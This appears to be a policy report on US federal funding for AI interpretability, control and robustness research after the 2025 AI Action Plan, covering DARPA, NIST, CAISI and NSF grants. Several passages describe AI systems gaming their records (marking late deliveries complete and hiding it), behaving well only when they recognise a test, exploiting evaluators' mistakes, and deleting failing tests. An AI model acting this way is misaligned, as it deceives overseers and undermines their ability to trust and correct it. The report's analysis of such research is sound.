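The White House released the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Kratsios directs, led the work and drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee. The plan contains about 100 recommendations on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

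*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) lists three of its recommended actions under the heading "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". The full text gives no funding amount or deadline for any of the three. The closest it comes to a timetable is a line in the introduction about policy goals for "near-term execution".

The plan could not itself provide money. The administration had already sent Congress its fiscal 2026 request, so fiscal 2027 was the first budget the plan could shape from the start. Agencies that wanted to begin sooner had to use money they already had.

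### The DARPA-led research programme

The White House gave DARPA the main task of leading a "technology development program" on all three subjects with CAISI and NSF. This was the most specific of the three recommendations because it put an agency with a large research budget in charge. It is also the one agencies clearly acted on, launching the program in 2026 as AI Forge.

DARPA had already run programmes on interpretability (Explainable AI) and robustness (GARD), though both had ended by July 2025. AI control was a newer subject, and the White House did not define it.

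The choice of lead agency affects which projects are likely to get funding. NSF's earlier safety programme accepted proposals with no military use, while DARPA looks for technology that the armed forces might adopt. CAISI could contribute its experience testing models, but it was a small office without a grant programme.

### The next national research plan

The White House also wanted the next National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan to prioritize "fundamental advancements" in the three subjects. OSTP was to lead the plan, which would succeed the 2023 version. Elsewhere in the Action Plan, the White House asked for the same plan to prioritize research on new kinds of AI with greater capabilities. OSTP could satisfy each request with a few sentences, without deciding how much money either kind of research should get.

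Work on the research plan had begun before the Action Plan came out. In April 2025, NSF asked the public for ideas. Nine months later, the House Science Committee's briefing paper still reported no other step. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* reported that OSTP still owed an AI plan in August 2026, probably this one. It is unclear whether OSTP published it before the end of the year.

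The delay matters less for spending than it might seem, because the 2023 plan had no budget either. But officials can cite a national research plan when they defend a project. Without a new one, an official who wanted to fund misalignment research could cite only the Biden administration's plan, which the current administration had promised to replace.

### The hackathon

The White House asked the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, CAISI, NSF and academic partners to coordinate a hackathon, a short, intensive event at which researchers from US universities would test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarized the idea as crowdsourced vulnerability testing.

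The White House did not explain "use control", which in nuclear weapons work means preventing unauthorized use. If the White House meant the same thing, participants would be checking who can operate a system rather than what goals it pursues. They might still find deceptive behaviour while testing for transparency, but a few days of testing is better for finding examples of bad behaviour than for learning its causes, which can take a research team years.

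Kratsios did not mention the hackathon in his written testimony to Congress in January 2026, nor did the House Science Committee in its briefing paper for the same hearing. It is unclear whether the agencies ever held one. It was probably the easiest of the three recommendations to neglect, because five agencies were involved and none was in charge.

### Why the White House wanted the research

The White House argues that the research matters to the military because people who cannot explain an AI system's output cannot predict its behaviour, and so cannot depend on it. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, linked this problem to hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce without warning.

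The weakest step in the argument is from explanation to prediction, because people can often predict things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience had shown them what it did. Similarly, an AI system that has passed enough realistic tests might be dependable even if no one can explain its decisions. The argument is stronger for war than for most other uses, because an enemy will try to create situations the testers did not foresee. Knowing what causes a model's decisions could then be more useful than a good test record.

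Misalignment would be a different reason to fund the same research. Suppose the army uses an AI system to schedule fuel deliveries. The White House's concern is that an officer cannot tell when the system will send trucks to the wrong place. An alignment researcher would also ask whether the system had learned to make its delivery record look good, for example by marking late deliveries as complete, and whether it would hide this from an inspector. The system might do both even if its behavior were very predictable.

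| | The White House's case | A case based on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Operators cannot tell when a system will fail | A system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended |
| Limits of ordinary testing | Tests may not resemble real conditions | A deceptive system may recognize a test and behave well during it |
| Where the danger arises | In defence and other high-stakes uses | Also during training and inside the company that built the system |
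| If the research fails | The military gets less use out of AI | Developers may have to delay or restrict a system |

The Action Plan does not mention misaligned goals, deception by a model or loss of control. In the introduction, the White House commits in general terms to monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The specific dangers in the plan's national security section are cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and other weapons, and security vulnerabilities, including backdoors in adversaries' systems.

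This omission did not stop agencies from funding misalignment research. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test is unpredictable in the way that worried the White House, so a DARPA manager could use the plan's reasoning to justify studying it. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for applicants, later went further by giving "internal misalignment" as a reason not to trust an AI agent.

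This report classifies the plan's research requests by the purpose the White House gave for them. Interpretability and control research fall under related methods, and adversarial robustness research falls under general trustworthy-AI research.

### Evaluation science and testbeds

The next part of the plan is about evaluations, the tests that people use to measure an AI system's performance and reliability. It has five recommendations, again with no money attached:

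- NIST, including CAISI, was to publish guidelines to help federal agencies test AI systems for their own work.
- NIST, the Energy Department, NSF and other science agencies were to support the science of measuring and evaluating AI.
- CAISI was to hold meetings on evaluation for agencies and researchers at least twice a year.
- The Energy Department and NSF were to invest in testbeds, which are secure, real-world settings for trying out AI systems.
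- The Commerce Department was to convene NIST's AI consortium to develop new ways of measuring AI.

The twice-yearly meetings are the only item with a target an outsider could check. NIST also went ahead with the consortium, which was recruiting members in May 2026.

The testbeds are the closest of the five to a request for spending. A testbed might be a hospital ward where researchers try out a system for scheduling nurses, with staff ready to take over if it fails. The White House suggested testbeds in agriculture, transport and healthcare, and wanted the testbeds to help researchers bring new systems to market, which is as much product development as safety research.

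Evaluation science could be very useful for work on misalignment. If a model can recognize a test, its score may not predict its later behavior, and correcting for that is a measurement problem. But the White House justified evaluations mainly as a way to measure reliability and performance in regulated industries. Most research of this kind is general trustworthy-AI research, so an agency could follow all five recommendations without studying deception.

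The plan's national security section also recommends that agencies including NIST and CAISI prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. Experienced researchers could help decide whether a test result is evidence about a model's goals. But NIST was losing staff throughout 2025, so it first had to stop people from leaving.

### The research priorities memos

Two months after the plan, the White House included some of the plan's research subjects in guidance for agency budgets. Each year, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and OSTP send agencies a memo on research priorities for the next budget they draft. Russell Vought, the OMB director, and Kratsios signed the fiscal 2027 memo on 23 September 2025. The memo came late in the process, since agencies usually send OMB their budget proposals in September.

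Vought and Kratsios (2025) discussed AI first in their memo, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*. They listed four areas of emphasis for fundamental AI research: "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems"; adversarial robustness, resilience and security; new AI architectures; and techniques that perform better or need less data. They separately asked for better methods of evaluating AI.

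Steerability, which usually means how readily people can direct a model's behaviour, is closer to everyday alignment work than anything in the Action Plan. Vought and Kratsios justified this research as a way to keep American leadership in AI and did not tie it to defence. A university team could therefore cite the memo to support a civilian project, such as a study of whether a model keeps following a correction after its user moves on to another task.

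The memo did not say how much agencies should spend. Vought and Kratsios warned that changes in funding levels might force agencies to reorganize programmes. An agency could therefore follow the memo by giving interpretability a larger share of a smaller budget, and researchers in the field might have no more money than before.

A year later, the administration's guidance no longer included AI interpretability, controllability or adversarial robustness among its priorities. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), which set the priorities for fiscal 2028, gave a central place to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to scientific research. It contrasted the programme with "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant".

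An official could put interpretability in that category, since the large AI companies have their own interpretability teams. A researcher could reply that companies have little reason to pay for tools that anyone can use. Kratsios and Vought told agencies to favour work that industry is unlikely to do, and they kept basic mathematics and computer science on the list, including the mathematics of control. A proposal on interpretability or control could still fit the new guidance, but it would need a longer argument than it did under the fiscal 2027 memo.

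### Supporters, sceptics and the January 2026 hearing

Several groups that work on AI risk welcomed the plan's passage on interpretability. In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, a post for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Nonnecke described a call for "major investment" in the three subjects as the heart of the plan. The Institute for Law & AI expected all three recommendations to help secure the most advanced systems. The Federation of American Scientists called the plan's wider research agenda ambitious and recognized some of its own proposals in it.

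They had good reason to be pleased. The administration had just removed "safety" from an institute's name, and now it was acknowledging that nobody fully understands advanced AI and that the government should help change that. But Nonnecke's "major investment" was a generous description of three unfunded recommendations.

Other recommendations had clearer funding. AIP reported that in the week after the plan came out, NSF promised new money for its AI institutes and for the next phase of a national computing resource for researchers. By January 2026, the House Science Committee had cited up to $100 million from NSF for remotely operated laboratories, and a project to build open AI models for science with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. The committee gave no figure for interpretability, control or robustness.

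Kratsios described the administration's progress at the committee's hearing on 14 January 2026. In written testimony published by the House Science Committee, he said the administration had "moved from strategy to execution". His examples included a review of regulations that hold back AI, the Genesis Mission, easier construction of data centres, and exports of American AI. He did not mention interpretability, control or robustness. Some work was under way, since DARPA held a workshop for its programme the same month, but the omission suggests that the subject was not among the achievements he most wanted to present.

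Democrats on the committee questioned whether the agencies could carry out the plan. Haley Stevens, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, objected to a $325 million cut to NIST and the loss of 500 jobs in its laboratory programmes, saying the cuts would hinder the agency's AI work (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026). Those figures came from the administration's budget request, which Congress had not adopted. Staff had already left, which was a more immediate problem, and other Democrats asked how turnover would affect the plan (Government Executive, *Democrats question White House tech lead*, 2026).

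The sceptics' objection fits the national research plan and the hackathon better than the main recommendation, since DARPA did start a programme. It also applies to the administration's next budget request, for fiscal 2027, which proposed cutting NSF by more than half and the Energy Department's Office of Science by 15%, according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?*.

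## The fiscal 2026 budget: cuts proposed, cuts refused

Before the Action Plan came out, the administration asked Congress for deep cuts at both NIST and NSF in its fiscal 2026 request. Congress refused most of them. The administration proposed $22.7 billion for the spending bill's "science agencies", mainly NASA and NSF, which was a third less than in fiscal 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The House committee approved $31.8 billion in September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Senate committee's version had $33.9 billion, almost exactly the fiscal 2025 level.

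Leading appropriators in both parties had signalled that they disagreed with deep cuts well before the final deal, according to AIP's *FY2026 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2025). The House passed the compromise bill by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, and President Trump signed it on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year. The White House had endorsed it by then, according to Federal Budget IQ, even though it gave the science agencies far more than the President had requested.

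The table below separates out earmarks, which are sums that Congress sets aside for local projects.

| | Fiscal 2025 | President's request, fiscal 2026 | Enacted, fiscal 2026 | Enacted compared with fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST laboratories, without earmarks | $857.2 million | $707.2 million | $843.9 million | −1.5% |
| NIST total, without earmarks | $1,157.0 million | $831.9 million | $1,183.9 million | +2.3% |
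| NIST total, with earmarks | $1,157.0 million | $831.9 million | $1,847.1 million | +60% |
| National Science Foundation | $9.06 billion | $3.9 billion | $8.75 billion | −3% |

The budget proposal would have cut NSF's funding by 57%, but Congress cut it by about 3%. Congress also barred cuts of more than 5% to any directorate compared with fiscal 2024, according to COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). That protected the computing directorate, which had run NSF's earlier AI safety programme, but the directorate could still choose which kinds of computing research to support. Federal Budget IQ highlighted one AI item for NSF, $30 million for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data. Alignment researchers could apply to use it, but so could researchers in other fields.

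The cut proposed for NIST was aimed at work other than AI. NIST planned to reduce or end work on firearm forensics, atomic spectroscopy, environmental measurement and health science, among other subjects. In its budget submission, it said that shrinking its laboratories would let it invest in priorities such as AI and quantum technology. It requested no increase for any programme, so AI would have been protected rather than expanded. Congress refused the cut, which probably helped NIST's other scientists more than its AI researchers.

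### Why the totals for NIST differ

NIST's budget either rose by 60% in fiscal 2026 or barely changed, depending on the source, mainly because of earmarks. *NIST Budget Update* (2026), a March briefing by Gates and Szakal from the agency's budget and policy offices, includes $405.3 million for local projects in the research account and $257.9 million for local construction. Together these are more than a third of NIST's $1.847 billion. NIST passes this money on to the recipients, so it cannot use it to hire model testers or buy computing time for its own laboratories.

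Fiscal 2025 had no earmarks because the full-year continuing resolution left them out. NIST's total rose by $690 million the next year, and $663 million of that was earmarks. The remaining $27 million reflects a $40 million increase for building repairs and a $13 million cut to NIST's laboratories.

In its summary of the final bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee announced $1.25 billion for research advances in fields including AI, quantum science and carbon dioxide removal, but that figure includes the $405.3 million in earmarks. The committee's claim that Congress rejected a $150 million cut to NIST's research is better supported, since the final bill restored about $137 million of it.

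The size of the proposed cut also depends on the starting year and the accounts included. NIST reported a $628 million reduction by comparing its request with fiscal 2024, when its budget included earmarks. Compared with fiscal 2025, the reduction is $325 million, the figure Haley Stevens used at the January hearing. The $125.5 million cut in NIST's submission covers only the "laboratory programs" budget line, while the $150 million cut also covers standards coordination and corporate services, which Congress funds from the same account. The table follows Gates and Szakal in treating the whole account, minus earmarks, as laboratory funding.

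Federal Budget IQ puts NIST's enacted research account $492 million above the request. NIST's own figures give a difference of $542 million, so the lower number is probably a mistake. The most useful figure for tracking research money is the $843.9 million for the laboratories, which AIP's method of excluding earmarks would also give.

### What the $55 million provision requires

In the explanatory statement, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million of its $843.9 million in laboratory funding, or about 6.5%, on its "ongoing" AI research and measurement science. The word "ongoing" allows NIST to comply by continuing existing projects. Congress did not describe the $55 million as an increase or ask for any new programme.

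NIST cannot easily ignore the instruction. Under section 4 of the act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), the explanatory statement has the same effect on how agencies allocate the money as a statement from a House–Senate conference committee. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies also need the appropriations committees' approval before they cut or reprogramme any activity listed in the statement, so NIST would need approval to spend $40 million on AI rather than $55 million.

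Congress provided "up to" $10 million for CAISI to expand NIST's AI work on research, standards and testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) treats this money as part of the $55 million. On that reading, NIST could spend less than $10 million through CAISI as long as its total AI spending reached $55 million. For example, it would comply if it spent $6 million through CAISI and $49 million on AI elsewhere.

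Congress had set the same $10 million maximum for the AI Safety Institute in fiscal 2024, so CAISI's share did not grow even though the Action Plan had given it more to do. In the June *NIST Budget Update* (2026), Gates and Szakal listed a starting budget of $11.0 million for CAISI, which the administration wanted to raise to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. They did not explain the extra $1 million. The $10 million limit may apply only to this provision, with NIST paying for some of CAISI's work from elsewhere in its budget.

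The provision sets a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI work. CAISI may receive at most $10 million of that, or 18%, and is not guaranteed anything. Some published accounts have misstated these terms. MacKenzie wrote in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* that NIST would get "up to $55 million" for AI, although that figure is the minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation later described the $10 million as "allocated" to CAISI, although it is only the most CAISI could receive.

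*NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026) gives the correct split between CAISI and the rest of NIST, but its title is misleading because the provision does not mention safety. Someone relying on the title could easily count the full $55 million as government spending on AI safety.

### What the other $45 million covers

If CAISI gets its full $10 million, NIST has at least $45 million for its other AI work. Laboratories throughout the agency study how to measure AI systems and also do research that "takes advantage of AI", according to NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). Training a model to sort microscope images of steel might well count as part of this work, but it would not belong in any of the three groups used here because it is materials research.

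NIST's SI Research, Measurement, and Standards Division shows the same mixture (SI is short for "super intelligence", the administration's newer term for AI). The division leads NIST's work on voluntary standards and guidelines for trustworthy systems. NIST says it also tests the use of AI to solve scientific and engineering problems in measurement. The standards work is general trustworthy-AI work, and the measurement work is mostly applied science.

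Some of NIST's evaluations outside CAISI are more relevant to deception. According to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, NIST researchers have tested tools for detecting AI-generated content, measured how persuasive deepfakes are, and observed how generative systems responded when users asked them to reveal that they were deepfakes. A system that falsely claims to be human is deceiving someone, but it may just be following its operator's instructions. Researchers would need different experiments to find out whether a model has goals of its own and hides them.

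The Action Plan had also given NIST work that has little to do with misalignment. In March 2026, NIST listed tasks that included removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks, and measuring how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks (NIST, 2026). It also listed the evaluation guidelines, the twice-yearly meetings and the consortium. Better evaluation methods could eventually help researchers who study misalignment, so the $45 million may have some relevance to the field. But none of the work described here has misaligned goals as its stated subject, and no particular share of the money can be counted as direct misalignment research.

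### The missing spending plan

NIST's spending plan, due by about 9 March 2026, would show how the agency divided the money. On 27 March, a timeline by Gates and Szakal listed the plan as still under review in the executive branch. Their timeline had the same label on 16 June, more than eight months into the fiscal year, although they may have reused the chart. It is unclear when the review ended or how much of the $55 million NIST had committed by then.

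In March, NIST described a general plan to protect measurement and standards for critical and emerging technologies, along with communications networks, cybersecurity and its measurement services, and to spread the $13 million reduction over everything else. NIST usually counts AI as a critical and emerging technology, so its AI researchers were probably safe from the cut. But NIST gave no amount for AI, and this general plan does not show which AI projects continued.

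The delay was less risky for NIST than it would have been for NSF, because NIST's research money does not expire. A late plan can still hold up hiring and new contracts, and it leaves Congress with less information. Federal Budget IQ noted that appropriators were supposed to have the fiscal 2026 plans before they held oversight hearings and began deciding fiscal 2027 funding.

### The MITRE centres

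On 22 December 2025, before the new budget, NIST announced $20 million for two centres run by the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that operates research centres for the federal government. It was NIST's largest publicly announced AI award of the period. One centre is meant to make American manufacturers more productive, and the other to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. MITRE (2025) said it would work with companies, universities and NIST's experts.

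The centres are to develop AI tools, including agents, and encourage manufacturers and infrastructure operators to use them. A factory might use an agent to reschedule production when a part arrives late, and a water company might use one to spot an intruder on its network. In its announcement, NIST also said the centres would evaluate technology and reduce the risks of relying on insecure AI. That work could qualify as general trustworthy-AI research, but the centres' main purpose is to get more companies to use AI.

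The $20 million award is twice the $10 million maximum that CAISI could receive under the fiscal 2026 provision, but CAISI's limit covers one year, and NIST did not say how long the award was meant to last. The award would come to $10 million a year if spread over two years, equal to CAISI's maximum, and $4 million a year if spread over five.

NIST said it would rely on "existing resources" for the centres. At the time, the government was operating under a continuing resolution, and the $55 million provision did not become law until a month later. The first payments therefore probably came from other money, perhaps left over from earlier years. NIST might still count later payments towards the $55 million minimum, since Congress did not define "AI research and measurement science" narrowly. Outsiders cannot check this without the spending plan.

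NIST was also planning an institute on AI for resilient manufacturing, with up to $70 million of its own money over five years and at least as much from nonfederal sources. NIST's share would average up to $14 million a year, again more than CAISI's maximum. The money would come through Manufacturing USA, a separate programme for which Congress provided $37 million in fiscal 2026, so it would not reduce funding for NIST's laboratories. NIST had expected to announce the award within months of December, but Gates and Szakal wrote in June that it had still not been announced.

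A legal commentary published by Mondaq described the centres and the institute together as a long-term federal commitment to spreading AI through industry, which is a fair account of the money's purpose. The funding also shows that NIST could find tens of millions of dollars for AI when a project matched the administration's economic aims, even while its overall laboratory budget was shrinking slightly.

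### Who asked for the money

Americans for Responsible Innovation led the best-documented campaign for NIST's AI funding. In 2025 it organized a letter supporting a larger NIST budget, signed by two dozen advocacy groups, universities and AI companies, according to MacKenzie. It also lobbied for the National AI Research Resource and for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on advanced chips. After the House vote, the group's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the money as a sign that both parties wanted American leadership in AI. He said developing new standards for evaluating AI risks required federal support.

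The group and 25 other organizations sent House appropriators another letter in April 2026, about fiscal 2027. The signatories included FAR.AI, which does alignment research, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI. Businesses including the software company Workday also signed, as did Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley.

They argued mainly that NIST's work keeps the United States ahead in AI, that measuring the technology's limits and risks builds public trust, and that any federal rules for AI will need sound test methods. They mentioned interpretability once and never mentioned deception or loss of control. For groups worried about misalignment, this was a sensible way to build a coalition with software companies and address a Republican Congress. But NIST can satisfy a request for competitiveness and trust without studying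 misalignment.

Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, emphasized the bill's benefits for competitiveness, exports and jobs. Her House counterpart, Tom Cole, wanted it to counter China's growing investment in basic research.

The effect of the lobbying is unclear. The Senate Appropriations Committee had already rejected the $150 million cut to NIST's research in its own July 2025 bill, and Congress also protected most other science agencies, including many that AI groups had not lobbied for. COSSA credits scientists' advocacy with securing the rule that limited cuts within NSF. The campaign may have helped preserve CAISI's $10 million maximum, but it did not raise it above the fiscal 2024 level.

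## National Science Foundation grants since mid-2025

Since July 2025, NSF has funded several university projects on interpretability and at least one on alignment through its general grant programmes. It does not appear to have held another competition devoted to AI safety, although it kept most of its budget in fiscal 2026 and could have funded more such research.

### What followed Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

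NSF had planned only two rounds of awards, and the last deadline passed a year before President Trump returned to office, so the new administration did not cancel the programme. NSF's archived page for the programme lists no successor, and there is no sign of a later call.

Researchers can apply to other programmes for funding on some of the same subjects. One NSF call covers cyber-physical systems (machines such as cars and power grids that depend on software). According to CPS-VO's *NSF Solicitation Seeks Proposals to Advance Future Cyber-Physical Systems Research*, NSF invites work under this call on assurance and formal verification (mathematical proof of safety), which would suit the type of engineering project the old programme mostly funded.

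A study of a chatbot's goals would more likely go to one of NSF's core computer science programmes, where it would compete with proposals on every other AI subject. In the old programme, safety proposals competed with one another for about $10 million a year that NSF had set aside. A core programme can reject every safety proposal and still spend all its money.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

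The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is running, and its NSF award lasts until April 2028. Anyone in research or education with a US affiliation or a US collaborator can use its computers for free, according to the project team's page, *The Fabric*. The team has added Workbench, a web application for running experiments without writing code.

By June 2026, NDIF was offering Meta's Llama 3.1 in three sizes, the largest with 405 billion parameters, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion. R1 is particularly useful for alignment work because it writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can compare that reasoning with the model's internal activity and look for mismatches.

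Both models were more than a year old by then, so researchers could not use them to study behaviour that appears only in newer systems. The Fabric also runs on only 32 graphics processors at the University of Illinois, and just eight of them are H200s, the more powerful type. Those eight probably lack the memory to hold both of the largest models at once without compressing them.

The team's figures for use of the Fabric are hard to interpret. It counted more than 110 published papers on its home page in June, but NDIF had listed only 32 on its publications page in April. The larger figure also covers the NNsight software, which researchers can run on their own machines. The team asks users to email it about their papers, so it may be missing some. Neither figure shows how many of the papers are about misalignment.

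### Grants to individual researchers

NSF publishes a record of every grant it makes, and anyone can search the abstracts by keyword. New grants appear after a delay, according to AI Analytics, a website that republishes the records. Nobody seems to have published a count of the grants on misalignment.

Web searches for "mechanistic interpretability", "AI alignment", "deception" and "scalable oversight" turn up seven NSF projects since July 2025 with known grant amounts, totaling $4.7 million. A full search of NSF's database would probably find more. Three of the seven, worth $2.3 million, have no particular link to misalignment, and the other four are worth $2.4 million.

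The grant closest to direct misalignment research is a $599,969 award to Scott Niekum at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which runs from September 2025 to August 2028. He is studying reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of training language models. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

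RLHF depends on assumptions about why people make the choices they do. For example, a reader might prefer the more confident of two answers because it is easier to follow. If developers treat that choice as evidence of accuracy, they will train the model to sound confident. Niekum's team plans to work out what people's preferences mean and use the results to improve training.

The abstract for the NSF grant *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment* describes a need for AI systems whose "goals and behaviors consistently reflect and support the intentions of their human users". The grant fits the direct group because this is nearly a definition of alignment. Someone could reasonably disagree, because the abstract also gives reliability and usefulness as reasons for the work, and the project concerns developers misreading what people want rather than models hiding their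 goals.

Ziyu Yao at George Mason University has a five-year, $674,100 grant for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Her team will examine how language models apply the rules of a programming language, recall knowledge and reason through problems while writing code. It will also study how training data and methods change those processes.

Interpretability researchers often have to design each experiment by hand, record the model's internal signals and work out what they mean. Yao plans to automate much of this with AI, because many older techniques are too slow for the largest models. She also wants to know whether interpretability can "help us build better AI systems", according to George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI's hood* (2026). The project belongs under related methods because its stated purpose is to make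 coding systems more transparent and useful. Researchers could later use the same tools to find out why a coding assistant deletes failing tests.

Two other five-year grants started in July 2026. Zhengming Ding at Tulane University is to receive $597,729 to build models that people can interpret from the start, according to NSF's *Toward Interpretable AI*. The models would learn patterns that mean something to a person and combine them in visible steps, whereas most interpretability researchers try to explain finished models. Ding's method may be hard to apply to today's large language models, which developers do not build this way.

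The other grant gives $487,997 to the University of Massachusetts Lowell to study how language models learn, keep and forget patterns in text. NSF's *From Learning to Forgetting* aims to address problems such as models copying misleading patterns or retaining private and outdated information. The project also aims to make models easier to control, in a broad sense, so it is a borderline case between related methods and general trustworthy-AI research.

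### Keywords that mislead

A keyword count would be unreliable because it would include the three projects with no particular link to misalignment. New York University and UMass Amherst share about $1.2 million for one of them, which has "Human-Model Alignment" in its title. The researchers want to understand how people derive meaning from sentences, and by "alignment" they mean getting a language model to process sentences as people do (NSF's *Semantic Focusing*). UMass Amherst received $432,656 of the total.

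In the $900,000 NSF project *Enabling Next-Generation Security Operations Center with A LLM-Powered Adaptive Cyber Deceptive Framework*, "deception" refers to deceiving hackers. Researchers will use a language model to help run decoys that draw attackers away from scientific computer networks. The third grant, *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, gave the National Academy of Sciences $250,000 for a workshop and paper on AI security.

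Words such as "control" can mislead in the same way. In November 2025, Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at UC Irvine, described an NSF project on how people make decisions with AI. He wants to help people "feel empowered and in control" (UC Irvine, *Improving human-AI decision-making*, 2025). But people can feel in control of a system that is deceiving them, so a study of loss of control would also have to measure whether they could correct the system.

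A keyword search can also miss relevant work. NSF's *Logic and the Theory of Neural Language Models* describes a $760,000 grant to the University of Notre Dame to study which tasks language models can and cannot perform. The results could help with safety guarantees, but the title does not include "alignment". The totals above exclude this grant because it may have started before July 2025.

### Private money for research on deception

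NSF's university partners study deceptive AI, but some of the clearest examples of this research rely on private funding. Shi Feng at George Washington University, a member of TRAILS, studies when and how models learn to mislead their human supervisors. He and his colleagues have found that models trained with RLHF can exploit their evaluators' mistakes by giving wrong answers that look correct.

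Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $820,000 to Feng's laboratory and $680,000 to his collaborator Kiante Brantley at Harvard for two years of work, according to George Washington University's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026). Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropy, also contributed. The researchers will build public tests for measuring deception and develop ways for people to detect it. They want these methods to work both on deception that emerges by accident and on examples that researchers create deliberately.

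Huang, a researcher at the University of Maryland, which leads TRAILS, also received a grant from Open Philanthropy. Her team looks for models that evade their own safety rules, such as one that refuses a harmful request in English but answers it when it is translated into another language (TRAILS's *Huang Awarded Open Philanthropy Grant to Study Evasive AI Behavior*).

The private grants are also larger per year. Feng's laboratory gets about $410,000 a year from Coefficient Giving, while Niekum gets about $200,000 from NSF and Yao about $135,000. NSF's grants last longer, which helps a professor who needs to support a doctoral student for five years. These few cases show that a philanthropic programme specifically seeks proposals on deception, while NSF no longer has such a programme. They do not prove that NSF refuses to fund this research, since Feng and Huang may never have applied to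 NSF for it.

### Institutes, data centres and regional hubs

NSF has put far more money into large AI programmes than into the individual grants described here.

| Programme | Date announced | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research institutes | July 2025 | $100 million, including private money | Five institutes, on subjects including materials science, education and the foundations of machine learning |
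| Integrated data systems | July 2026 | $83 million | Platforms that connect scientific data with computing |
| State and regional AI hubs | August 2026 | $100 million | Up to 10 partnerships: coordination, training and teaching |
| NAIRR Operations Center | September 2026 | $35 million over five years | A national portal, user support and training |

Researchers can use the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) free of charge. NSF awarded testbed grants to Rutgers, Cornell, Maryland and Michigan, as the Action Plan had recommended. The grants were meant to speed up the testing and use of AI in important sectors, according to the trade news site Executive Gov.

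NSF has not announced a share of funding for safety in any of these programmes. Each institute gets about $4 million a year, according to *NSF Announces $100M for AI Research Institutes* (Griffin, 2026), a post on a commercial site for grant applicants. That is about 30 times what Yao receives. An institute on the foundations of machine learning might help alignment researchers, but NSF presented the institutes mainly as a source of practical AI applications and trained workers.

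NSF will mainly fund coordination, training and curriculum development at the hubs, and it expects states, companies, universities and philanthropies to contribute to the computers, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026). Researchers studying misalignment could benefit once a hub is running, depending partly on how much these partners contribute.

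NAIRR has the clearest link to safety. One of its goals is to "advance AI interpretability, security and trust" (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*). The others are to speed up discovery, train workers and get more people to use public and private computing resources. The pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026, but NSF has not said how many worked on interpretability.

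### How free computing time helps alignment research

A grant of free computing time can support alignment research without appearing in any safety budget. Suppose a doctoral student wants to train 20 copies of a small model, half of them with a hidden goal, and test whether an interpretability method can identify which copies have it. A philanthropy pays her stipend and NAIRR provides the computing time. If she would otherwise have spent $30,000 renting computers, the government has in effect contributed $30,000 to alignment research, but it records the spending only as infrastructure.

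The Fabric also uses NAIRR resources. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* highlights it as one of five projects. Another, from the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, is adversarial robustness research showing that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. The other three are about crop pests, cancer treatment and whether AI can untie knots.

Free computing time is a hidden form of support that could be important for a small research group. But it does not cover salaries, so it is more useful to researchers who already have a grant than to those looking for their first one.

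### Fewer new awards

NSF made 8,377 awards in fiscal 2025, down 21%, according to AIMBE (2026), an institute for medical and biological engineers. By April 2026, NSF was making awards even more slowly than in fiscal 2025, and the slowdown affected every directorate, including computing (APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026)). New grants and competitive renewals, which go through full peer review, were especially low.

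The late fiscal 2026 budget probably explains part of the delay, and NSF still has until September 2027 to commit most of the money. In August 2026 the agency announced $1.5 billion in new funding opportunities (Jamison, 2026). A delay can still do harm if a professor loses a student or research assistant while waiting. CNSF (2026), a coalition that lobbies for the agency's budget, asked Congress to ensure that NSF obligated all its fiscal 2026 money.

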